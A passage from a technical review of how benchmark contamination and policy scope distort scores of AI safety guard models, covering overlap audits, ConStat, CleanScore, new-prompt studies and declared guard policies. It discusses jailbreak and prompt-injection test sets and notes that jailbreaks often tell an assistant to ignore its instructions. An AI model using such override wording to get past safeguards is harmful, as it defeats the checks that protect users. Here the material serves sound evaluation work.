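C(t, d) = |G(t) ∩ G(d)| / |G(t)|,

the share of the test item's n-grams that also occur in the training text. The auditor calculates this for every training text and keeps the highest value.

For example, the test prompt "how do I kill a Python process that will not stop" and the training prompt "how do I kill a Python process on a remote server" each have 11 words and therefore nine 3-grams. They share five, from "how do I" to "a Python process", so containment is 5/9, or 0.56. An audit would count this as a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

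A related measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of distinct n-grams across both texts. Here it is 5/13, or 0.38. If the whole test prompt appeared in a 200-word training conversation with no repeated 3-grams, containment would be 1 but Jaccard similarity would be 9/198, or about 0.05. Containment is therefore better for finding test items inside long conversations, while Jaccard similarity suits duplicates of about the same length. Large audits often estimate Jaccard similarity with MinHash, which compresses each text into a short signature to avoid comparing every pair in full.

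The results of an n-gram check depend heavily on n. Oblakov and colleagues first filtered their training data with runs of four characters, which matched so much ordinary text that the rule removed 92–96% of the candidate rows. They then switched to runs of three words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tried values of n from 1 to 13 on the training data for a guard called Tri-Guard. Short runs overlapped with the test because they consisted of common words, but the overlap fell to 0% at n = 10 and stayed there at n = 13. Long runs avoid chance matches but miss edited copies, since one changed word can break up to n of them. They also can't find items shorter than n words, such as the Python prompt above, which has no 13-grams.

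None of these methods finds a good paraphrase. "What's the way to terminate a stuck Python program?" shares no 3-grams with the test prompt, although it means almost the same thing. Semantic search can find such paraphrases. It converts each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the training text whose embedding is most similar to the test prompt's. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses this method to look for semantic duplicates of reasoning and coding problems in training corpora. *ToolSafe* (2026) applies it to a guard for agents, and reports the highest and mean similarity, and the shares of test samples below 0.80 and 0.90. Reporting several figures helps because no particular similarity score separates copies from texts that are only similar.

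Semantic similarity is especially hard to use for detecting contamination in guards because many training sets deliberately pair a harmful prompt with a benign one on the same topic, such as drugs and pharmacology. Prompts with similar meanings can therefore have opposite labels. When Oblakov and colleagues tried a stricter rule for near matches, based on shared words, it removed too many of the benign prompts from these pairs. A strict semantic filter would have the same problem.

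After finding the matches, the auditor removes them from the test and rescores the guard. A lower score may mean the guard had memorised those items, but they may also have been easier than the rest. Even if the score stays the same, the guard may have learned something from the matching items that helps with the rest of the test. Retraining the guard without the overlapping examples tests more directly whether they raised its score. *StepGuard* (2026) first compared an agent guard's training data with the test. At least 99.7% of test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or higher, but the tool descriptions could still overlap. *StepGuard* then retrained the guard without the fine-tuning examples whose tools were too similar to the benchmark's, and the guard's scores showed no systematic decline.

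### Baszta: a benchmark in the training pool

Górski and colleagues normalised the texts and looked for exact matches between Baszta's training pool and seven Polish test sets. For this audit, the pool included the validation data they used to set thresholds.

| Test set | Rows | Found in the pool | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded it |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded it |
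| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Dropped the matches, kept 851 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Dropped the matches, kept 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept all |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Kept all |
| Gadzi Język | 520 | 0 | Kept all |

Someone added PL-Guard's test rows to Baszta's training pool as an ordinary data source, possibly because the benchmark has careful manual labels and 200 safe examples. Those qualities would otherwise have made it an excellent external test. Baszta's F1 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, with a false-positive rate of 1.0% and no decline on the adversarial version. On the four external benchmarks that the team kept, its F1 ranged from 0.562 to 0.671. Górski and colleagues attribute the PL-Guard results to memorisation. The gap in F1 supports that explanation, although the other benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in what they count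 as harmful.

The audit was less thorough for the benchmarks that remained. KLEJ CBD comes from the PolEval cyberbullying data, which is also one of Baszta's training sources, so some of the remaining posts may be near-copies of training posts. Górski and colleagues call the result on those posts "zero-shot", meaning that Baszta had no training for that task, but they look more like a sibling split of the training data. This affects one of their main findings, because Baszta has its largest lead over Sójka on KLEJ CBD, 0.671 to 0.438.

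Training on a sibling split doesn't guarantee a high score, however. Baszta also trained on vulgar posts from BAN-PL, but Sójka still had a higher F1 and a much lower false-positive rate on the remaining BAN-PL posts. BAN-PL tests whether a guard can predict which posts moderators removed, so training on the vulgar posts may have taught Baszta the wrong boundary.

Górski and colleagues could audit only their own data. They verified that none of the remaining rows had an exact copy in Baszta's pool, but they had to assume the same for other guards, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

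### HiveTraceGuard-Pro: overlap that filtering missed

Oblakov and colleagues filtered their training data against four internal test sets, including Aegis 2.0. After training, they scanned all 736,803 message and metadata texts in the corpus for overlap with almost every benchmark they had scored. To test the scan, they put test rows into the corpus. Containment was 1.000 for the full rows and at least 0.70 in every set after they cut 20% off the rows.

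The scan still found substantial overlap:

| Test set | Overlap | Effect of removing matches |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | At least 27.1% | Recall of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.823 without exact matches, unchanged; 0.809 without items at 50% containment |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |
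| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42% | F1 changes by less than 0.005 |

The original filter covered Aegis 2.0, but the filtering rules differed between stages of assembling the training data. The stage that supplied most of the corpus removed only exact matches of whole messages at least 40 characters long and flagged near matches for review. A developer's statement that it "decontaminated" the training data is therefore weak evidence of how much overlap remained.

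The small changes in the right-hand column suggest that memorising individual rows accounts for little of the guard's score on Aegis. The S-Eval result is harder to interpret. The overlap was all in one category of attacks, whose publicly available wrapper texts also appeared in training. The guard's recall on that category was 0.996. Oblakov and colleagues removed the whole category, leaving 9,000 items. The 2.2-point decline therefore combines the effect of exposure with a change in the test's difficulty.

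The guard missed only four of 4,417 attacks in the Russian injection test, so recall stays close to 1 whichever items are removed, and rescoring can't settle the result. The remaining items aren't clean either, because the test's source collection was also used for training, and some rows were turned into obfuscated training examples that a word-matching scan can't detect. Oblakov and colleagues say that the recall of 0.999 should not count as an independent estimate of how well the guard generalises.

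Translation can hide overlap from a scan that compares texts within one language. The English injection set consists of the same 4,417 items as the Russian one, yet the scan found an overlap of only 0.07%. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall was 0.88 on the English version, 12 points lower than on the Russian one. Memorised Russian items could explain this gap, but the Russian versions may just be easier for some guards to flag. The smallest Qwen3Guard shows a 16-point gap in the same direction, with a recall of 0.73 in English and 0.894 in Russian.

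In their audit, Oblakov and colleagues rescored only their own guard, so the results don't provide a clean ranking against its rivals. They flag one rival, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, because its training data partly derive from Aegis 2.0 and overlap with the held-out portions. That guard has the highest F1 (0.87) on Aegis prompts among the 15 in their main table. Several guards without the flag score 0.86, so the overlap may have made little difference to the score, but it could easily have put the guard first.

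### When the training data are closed

An outsider usually can't run any of these searches, so the best starting point is the developer's account of the training data in a paper, model card or dataset documentation. If the account names a training dataset, the outsider can check whether the benchmark is a sibling split of it. A phrase such as "derived from" or "augmented with" points to near-copies or shared sources. The outsider should record exposure separately for each guard and benchmark, since a guard can be heavily exposed to Aegis and not at all to XSTest.

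If the documents don't address a type of exposure, the right entry is "unknown". Angulo and colleagues make this a valid answer in their disclosure form, which accompanies a score rather than a benchmark. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five types of exposure. Even a fully public fine-tuning set doesn't show what the base model was trained on. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that knowing a model was trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, does not prove that it never saw a particular question-answering benchmark. Its experiment can measure the effect of extra exposure by continuing to train two copies of a model in the same way except for the benchmark items.

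Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, and at least four of the guards it compares are NVIDIA's. Artificial Analysis states that the analysis "was conducted independently" and publishes the prompts and settings for each guard, which lets others check much of the work. NVIDIA's own Aegis 2.0 isn't one of the tests, which also counts in favour of independence. But the statement covers only the analysis, and Artificial Analysis doesn't say who chose the datasets and models or what NVIDIA contributed.

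At least one guard in the comparison has been exposed to a test through its vendor. The Allen Institute for AI produced both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, and almost certainly trained WildGuard on the training split of the dataset that WildGuardTest comes from. The article gives no information about the training data for the other guards, including NVIDIA's, so we can't tell whether any of them were trained on the training splits of the WildGuard or ToxicChat data.

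Training on ToxicChat's training half raised the F1 of Lin and colleagues' small classifier by 20.5 points. A gain of that size on one test would raise Artificial Analysis's three-test average by 6.8 points. A large modern guard would probably gain less, but even a third of that could change the ranking of guards with similar averages.

### Testing the model's behaviour

Another approach is to test the model itself for signs of exposure. Some methods check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to benchmark text. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that these tests perform near chance in a fair comparison, where the exposed and unexposed texts come from the same source and period. A method that examines the model's internal activations did little better when the model had been exposed to each item once or twice, with AUROCs of 54.0% and 51.9%.

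Later training can also weaken the signs of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this on a model contaminated through supervised fine-tuning and then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Afterwards, three kinds of detector had average AUROCs between 47% and 57%, and the study concludes that more reinforcement learning makes contamination harder to detect. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

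Exposure is harder to test for in a guard that outputs a single word, such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro. An outsider can't ask it to continue text from a benchmark, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did with base models. The outsider could run that test on the public base model the guard was fine-tuned from, but that wouldn't show whether the benchmark was in the guard's fine-tuning data.

Benchmark authors can make exposure easier to detect in advance. *Excess Separability* recommends including a canary, a unique string that should never appear in a training corpus, and reserving a randomly chosen set of matching items. If a guard does much better on the published items than on the reserved ones, exposure is a much more plausible explanation than a difference in difficulty. This comparison only works if the reserved items stay private.

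### ConStat and performance-based tests

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) looks for inflated scores without trying to find the training items. It defines contamination by its result, which is unusually high performance on one benchmark that doesn't carry over to a similar one. Under the definition used here, a guard can be contaminated without any gain in its score, so what *ConStat* measures is better called inflation.

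The method needs a target model M, its original benchmark D, a reference benchmark D_ref for the same task, and a group of reference models. It has four steps:

1. Score the reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Fit a curve H that converts a score on D_ref into the score one would expect on D. This corrects for one benchmark being harder.
3. Score the target on both, and calculate δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)), where S_D(M) and S_ref(M) are its two scores.
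4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the items and the reference models, to estimate how easily chance could produce a δ that large.

Dekoninck and colleagues give an example in which a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Models at that level typically score 37% on the original benchmark, but this one scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. Comparing 72% with 60% directly would underestimate the inflation because the original benchmark is harder.

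The choice of reference benchmark determines what a positive result means. If D_ref contains rewordings of the original items, a large δ suggests that the model memorised their exact wording, which the paper calls syntax-specific contamination. If D_ref contains new items made in the same way, a large δ means that the model learned the original items, whatever their wording, and the contamination is sample-specific. The benchmark-specific version uses a different benchmark for the same task. Training on a sibling split would show up mostly in this last version, since a guard trained on half of ToxicChat should also do well on new prompts collected and labelled the same way.

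Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat by deliberately contaminating two small language models in various ways. It detected 89% of the syntax-specific cases and 98% of the sample-specific ones, compared with 85% and 71% for the best earlier methods. Most of those methods had an unrealistic advantage, because the team set their thresholds using data known to be clean. The experiments used general benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, so the detection rates may not apply to guards.

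A tester could in principle use ConStat on guards without seeing their training data. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models, and Oblakov and colleagues have already run 35 guards in one harness. AUROC would work better than F1 because the guards' thresholds differ. It would be harder to find reference guards that haven't been exposed themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that contaminated reference models make the test more conservative. If most guards have trained on ToxicChat's training half, the curve fitted to their scores will include the resulting advantage, and the test will miss it.

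The opposite risk is that ConStat reports inflation when a guard does better on D than on D_ref because the labels in D fit the guard's declared policy. Even rewording a prompt can change whether it is harmful, so someone has to recheck the labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes more generally that ConStat needs a defensible reference and provides statistical, not causal, evidence.

*CleanScore* (2026) tries to measure the limits of such tests. It develops audits that need only a model's outputs, with negative controls (cases where the audit should find nothing) and bounds on how much score inflation the audits could miss. It describes a reanalysis of ConStat's published outputs for 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned under known contamination conditions. With the fine-tuned versions, an auditor can compare the test's result with what happened in training.

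*CleanScore* also tests 20 strategies for updating a benchmark to resist contamination. No strategy that preserved the items' meaning improved resistance significantly across all the benchmarks, so rewording ToxicChat would be a doubtful way to get a clean test. New items avoid that problem but may be harder, which is why ConStat compares the target's change in score with the changes in other models' scores. Young found a large drop on new prompts and suggested that it might reflect contamination, but this result needs the same kind of correction for difficulty.

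## Does a lower score on new prompts show contamination?

A lower score on new prompts is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because new prompts usually differ from the old ones in several ways. The drop that Young found is an example. He tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published datasets: JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training), and ordinary conversations. He wrote the other 145 for the study.

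Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young says this pattern is consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly with contamination. He adds that contamination "cannot be definitively proven", because the gap could also come from a different kind of prompt, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in capability. He recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy.

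At least four things can produce a gap like this:

- **Class mix.** The new set has a different share of harmful prompts.
- **Difficulty.** The new prompts are harder to judge, even for a guard that has seen neither set.
- **Policy scope.** The new set counts some prompts as harmful that the guard's declared policy doesn't cover.
- **Contamination.** The guard learned the public items or close copies of them.

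Training on a sibling split or on imitations of the public benchmarks can also produce a gap.

### The share of harmful prompts

Harmful prompts make up about 62% of Young's public set and 93% of his new one. Because accuracy depends on that mix, a guard that misses most harmful prompts will lose accuracy on the new set even if its behaviour stays the same.

A guard that flags 22% of harmful prompts and passes 97% of benign ones, close to LlamaGuard-3-8B's overall rates, would have an expected accuracy of 0.615 × 22 + 0.385 × 97 = 51% on the public set and 0.931 × 22 + 0.069 × 97 = 27% on the new one. LlamaGuard-3-8B actually scored 51.1% and 24.8%, so the change in the mix of harmful and benign prompts alone accounts for nearly all of its 26-point drop.

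Young doesn't report recall separately for the public and new prompts, but we can calculate a range for each from his tables. The stated totals are 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts. The new set has 135 harmful and 10 benign prompts, which leaves 800 harmful and 500 benign in the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B judged 36 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Between 0 and 10 of those were benign, so it flagged between 26 and 36 of the 135 harmful ones. It flagged 204 harmful prompts in total, so it flagged between 168 and 178 of the 800 public ones.

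The same calculation gives these ranges for eight guards, in percent:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
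| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

(Young's generalisation table omits the tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard, and WildGuard's printed figures don't quite add up.)

The calculation uses the paper's stated totals, but the rows of its dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts rather than the stated 1,445. The extra 100 are all benign. The stated totals are probably right, because they reproduce the printed accuracies of all eight guards in the table above. Perhaps the dataset table lists JailbreakBench's 100 benign prompts but they were not used in the test. If so, the public benign prompts in the test were all ordinary conversations, which are easier for guards to classify correctly than benign prompts on sensitive topics.

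LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had about the same recall on both sets. LlamaGuard lost 26 points of accuracy and Granite Guardian lost 6.5, mainly because Granite Guardian blocks or fails to classify about a third of benign prompts. Benign prompts had therefore contributed less to its accuracy, which fell less when most of them were gone.

Using the gap as the main measure of a guard is also a problem, because a small gap is a good result only if the guard performed well on the first set. A guard that flagged half of all prompts at random would score about 50% on both sets and have almost no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B isn't random, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

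The change in class mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result. If the model's recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same, that change would have lowered its accuracy by less than one point. But its recall fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

### Subtler prompts and disputed labels

The new prompts were subtler than many of the public ones. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, such as asking for a phishing email. Many of the new prompts place the request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. Young's explanation for the gap is that guards can easily recognise the public prompts from their wording but have to infer the user's intent in the new ones.

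His error rates by category support this:

| Prompts | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench categories | 8.9–27.8% |
| Two public jailbreak collections | 54.8% and 56.9% |
| New, framed as research | 76.6% |
| New, framed as business | 96.8% |

The two jailbreak collections are public too, and one contains real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. The guards still got more than half of those verdicts wrong. Being public doesn't by itself make a prompt easy for guards, so the contrast between JailbreakBench and the new prompts probably reflects difficulty as well as any exposure. The study's author also wrote the new prompts, and he acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks he expected to succeed.

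Some of the new prompts may not be harmful under the guards' policies. In one, a customer asks a shop for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. A shop may want its assistant to refuse, but a general safety guard has little reason to flag the request. One of the paper's ten "boundary cases" is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the answer is ordinary safety advice. Young counts 87.8% of the verdicts on boundary cases as missed harm, so at least nine of the ten must have been labelled as prompts to refuse.

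The annotators of the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89, which shows that they applied the same standard. But each guard has its own policy, so deciding which prompts it should have flagged requires comparing each prompt with that policy, as the next section explains.

Even without that comparison, we can check how much scope could matter for Qwen3Guard. If all 30 prompts about boundary cases, social pressure and mental health were outside its policy, and it missed every one, its recall on the other 105 harmful prompts would be between 37% and 47%. Also excluding the 28 business prompts on the same assumptions would raise this to between 51% and 64%. Its recall is still far below 90%, even though these assumptions are as favourable to Qwen3Guard as possible. The 77 remaining prompts may be harder, so low recall on them isn't evidence of contamination.

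### GuardNet and the detector that scored zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about memorisation, based on a larger drop. They compared their small detector of prompt injection and jailbreaks with several other models. One of these, a detector from the security company Protect AI, had an F1 of 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, the 200 requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to newer attacks.

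The two sets test different things. The 50-prompt set contains prompt injections, jailbreaks and benign prompts. The harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for harmful content, with no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the detector classifies inputs as injected or benign, and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A request for a defamatory article contains no injection, so the detector is correct to pass it under that policy.

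The detector's results on JBB-Behaviors fit this explanation. It flagged 0% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones, which is roughly what an injection detector should do when there are no injections. Its recall on harmful requests is therefore zero, which makes its F1 zero regardless of how well it detects injections.

The card's warning about jailbreaks doesn't fully explain the results, because the detector scored perfectly on the 50-prompt set and so must have flagged the jailbreaks in it. Jailbreaks often tell the assistant to ignore its instructions, which closely resembles an injection. Protect AI also lists a public jailbreak dataset among its training sources, so the detector could have learned to recognise familiar jailbreak wording, which may have helped it on the 50 prompts. But it can't have memorised the test itself, because Neves and colleagues used a language model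 to generate the prompts for their own private test. They acknowledge only that the language model may have reproduced attack patterns that were already public.

Neves and colleagues describe the JBB-Behaviors scores as the highest F1 at any threshold, but a reported score of zero can't be the maximum. The dataset has equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, so a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.667. The zero probably comes from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 is less than 0.05 above the score from flagging everything, even at a threshold chosen on the same data.

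GuardNet's F1 also fell, from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.714. Neves and colleagues attribute that drop to threshold calibration and unfamiliar data. They could have considered the same explanations for the rival's drop. A fairer test of memorisation would use new injection attacks and harmless text with similar wording. Protect AI reports a recall of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on. This is the developer's own figure, but it is evidence against a complete failure to generalise.

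### Rewriting the public items

The most direct way to hold difficulty and policy scope constant is to rewrite each public item without changing its meaning or its correct label. *CleanScore* does this for general language models with two new versions of each question. It subtracts the average score on the new versions from the score on the original, then averages over all the questions. The resulting gap is

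Δ = τ + b,

where τ is the advantage from exposure and b is the gap that an unexposed model would show because the rewrites are harder or easier. To estimate b, an auditor can write some items that have never been public, rewrite them in the same way, and measure the gap on those. This estimate has its own uncertainty, and b may differ between the private items and the benchmark.

The correction can be large. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed the published ConStat outputs and found that rewording HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, lowered the accuracy of clean models by about 21 points. Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor would have reported severe contamination where there was none.

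Rewriting can also hide contamination, because a model that has memorised an item may still answer it correctly when it is reworded. *CleanScore* deliberately trained four small language models on 100 public mathematics problems, repeating each run with four random seeds. Relative to problems left out of training, accuracy on the leaked problems rose by 25 points in their original wording and by 19 points in paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would therefore reveal only a 6-point difference. The paper estimates that such a comparison would miss 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

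An audit can miss contamination if it rewrites only part of each item. In another *CleanScore* experiment, the rewrites changed multiple-choice science questions but kept the answer options. Leaking the questions with their answers raised accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 on the rewrites, so the audit's gap was −2 points. A guard test could fail in the same way if it put a reworded request inside an unchanged jailbreak template, since the guard may have memorised the template.

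A gap of zero after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that a guard is uncontaminated. *CleanScore*'s full decision rule, which allows for uncertainty in b, detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of simulated audits with 200 public items.

### Writing new items to the old specification

New items with different content remove the advantage of remembering a particular request, whatever its wording. For a fair comparison, the new items need the same source, sampling method, labelling instructions and mix of harmful and benign items as the originals. *CleanScore* cites GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems written to match the public benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others scored about the same on both sets.

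Xiao and Cheng give an example where testing with new items reveals contamination that testing with rewrites misses. Some of the models they examined had trained on paraphrases of the test, not on the originals. Comparing originals with paraphrases made these models look uncontaminated, with a corrected gap of −9 points, but comparing paraphrases with newly written items showed a 33-point advantage for the paraphrases.

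It is hard to match new prompts to old ones when testing guards. ToxicChat uses real prompts from spring 2023, so more from that period are available only if its developers kept some back. Prompts from today's users would differ in subject and style, and so might also differ in difficulty. Benchmarks written to a specification, such as JailbreakBench, are easier to extend.

Young's result could be tested by writing new, plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench's categories and checking that they are as difficult as the originals. If Qwen3Guard flagged the new requests as often as the originals, its low recall on Young's 145 prompts would probably come from the style or scope of those prompts. If it flagged the new requests much less often, contamination would be much more plausible.

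Like the matching versions of ConStat, tests with new or rewritten items largely fail to detect the benefit of training on another split of the same benchmark. Xiao and Cheng had only two models trained solely on a benchmark's legitimate training split, and these models' average gap between original and paraphrased items was −1.2 points after correction.

### Comparing overlapping and non-overlapping rows

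When the training data is available, an auditor can compare the guard's results on test rows that overlap with that data and rows that don't. As with the overlap audits in the previous section, the guard may score higher on the overlapping rows because they are easier. *Excess Separability* explains that overlapping rows would often be easier because easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic and are more likely to appear repeatedly online.

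It proposes measuring an item's difficulty as the share of unexposed reference models that get it right, then resampling the two groups of rows so that their difficulties match. For a guard, the auditor should do this separately for harmful and benign items. Otherwise the overlapping rows may contain more of one class, and the comparison will have the same flaw as Young's accuracy figures.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every leaked item wrong and keeps the total number of items fixed, which avoids having to estimate difficulty. Under this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The result is deliberately pessimistic, since the model would presumably have answered some leaked items correctly without having seen them. If a guard has a recall of 0.999 and 27.1% of the harmful items overlap with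 its training data, as in the Russian injection test from the previous section, the rule reduces its recall to about 0.73. The other items alone support a recall no higher than that, though the guard's true recall may be higher.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed guards

If new items can't be made equally difficult, unexposed guards can show how much harder they are. The tester runs exposed and unexposed guards on both the old and the new items and compares the drops. These recall figures are invented:

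| | Old items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed guards | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| Unexposed guards | 82% | 72% | 10 points |

The unexposed guards had not memorised any items but still lost 10 points, so the tester attributes 10 points of the other group's 16-point drop to harder items. Contamination may account for the remaining 6 points, but attributing all 16 to it would seriously overestimate its effect.

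The calculation assumes that both groups would have lost the same number of points if neither had been exposed. This is doubtful when they start from very different levels. LlamaGuard-3-8B flags only about 22% of Young's public harmful prompts, so its recall cannot fall by 50 points. The assumption also fails if the new items fall outside one group's policies more often than the other's, or if the groups respond differently to indirectly worded requests. As with ConStat's reference models, if some models treated as unexposed had in fact been exposed, the calculation underestimates contamination.

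Finding a suitable unexposed group may be the hardest part. Xiao and Cheng tried to sort general language models by whether they came out before or after each benchmark. In one collection of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no unexposed model. In a larger collection of 69, the few unexposed models were old and weak, and the estimated effect changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the items. They got a stable estimate only when they chose a benchmark where the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. A guard tester could look for a similar overlap by matching guards on recall and false-positive rate, using a third test that none of them had trained on.

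Young's data allow a rough version of the comparison. Qwen3Guard-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B both perform well on the public prompts and wrongly block a similar share of benign prompts overall, about 9% and 12%. On the new prompts, Qwen3Guard's recall fell by 53 to 62 points and Granite's by 31 to 40. Difficulty that affects both guards equally can't explain this difference of at least 13 points. The difference is therefore better evidence of a problem specific to Qwen3Guard than its 57-point drop in accuracy. But Young doesn't establish which guard had seen which prompts, and the difference could also come from the guards' policies or from training on different styles of attack.

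Researchers can avoid relying on similar groups by choosing which answers each model sees in training. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task. He trained one version of each model on the answers to half of the tasks and a second version on the answers to the other half. For every task, one version had therefore seen the answer and the other had not, and the task was equally difficult for both. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two programming languages, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks.

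A guard developer could do the same by splitting a benchmark at random and training one copy of the guard on each half. The size of Singh's effect wouldn't carry over, because his tasks had arbitrary answers and each training record appeared 32 times. The developer would learn how much a known amount of exposure changes that guard's recall and false-positive rate, but an outsider couldn't use the experiment to determine how much exposure a finished guard had already had.

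## Does a test item fall within the guard's declared policy?

When a guard passes a harmful prompt, it may have made a mistake, or it may have no rule against that kind of harm. A benchmark score counts both as misses. Protect AI's injection detector, for example, had a recall of zero on JailbreakBench's harmful requests, which contained no injections. To separate mistakes from policy gaps, a tester has to compare each item with the guard's declared policy. An item is in-policy if that policy requires the guard to judge it safe or unsafe by a stated rule, and out-of-policy if it doesn't.

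### Finding the declared policy

A guard's policy may be spread over several texts. The model card or paper gives the guard's purpose and exclusions, the taxonomy lists its harm categories, and the prompt template contains the text the guard receives with each item. These don't always match. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows a Llama Guard prompt with only the names of the 14 categories, such as "Defamation", and offers full descriptions as an alternative. The tester should record which version the guard received.

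Category names can mislead. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers only deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, although the name suggests any political argument. Its "Unethical Acts" category covers any immoral or unethical content, which is so broad that few harmful items clearly fall outside it.

Some rules also contradict the labels a benchmark would normally use. Under the first Llama Guard's self-harm rule, if a user implies an intent to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. A guard that flags such a response is correct under this policy, though many annotators would label the response safe.

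The most useful policies state what they leave out. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes the Polish guard that appeared earlier under its other name, Sójka. The guard's five categories deliberately exclude disinformation, jailbreaking and copyright violations, partly because judging them often requires facts that change or context outside the text.

The tester also needs to know what each definition describes. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 category definitions from 17 guards, benchmarks and usage policies. Of these, 104 describe a model's output, 25 a user's intent and 15 a user's situation. The other 30 give too little detail to classify.

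All 14 category definitions for Llama Guard 3 and 4 describe responses. To apply them to prompts, a tester needs an extra rule, such as "a prompt is unsafe if it asks for a response of this kind". That rule can make the policy very broad. One category covers responses containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a question about the side effects of a painkiller could count as unsafe under the policy. Few testers would want that result, but those who use a different rule should write it down.

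### Vague and hidden policies

Sometimes the documents don't settle whether an item is covered. Chance and Chang (2026) studied this in *Policy Over Purpose* using reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They compared the policies of four moderation systems with how those systems treated 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community.

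| System | What its policy covers | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Prohibits racial slurs, permits positive references to a protected group | Which rule applies to a reclaimed slur |
| Llama Guard 3 | Content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics | Little, if the speaker belongs to the group |
| WildGuard | A category for toxic language and hate speech, with no definition | Whether reclaimed slurs are covered at all |
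| OpenAI's moderation model | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate | The score at which such content becomes unacceptable |

Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses, almost always under its hate category. Chance and Chang argue that the category's definition, read faithfully, wouldn't cover these uses. The criticism is reasonable, but the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a guard can't determine from the post alone.

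WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example and nearly every derogatory one. It clearly can't tell the two apart, but without a definition nobody can say which flags were wrong under its own policy. WildGuard was also built for conversations with chatbots, and these examples were standalone posts.

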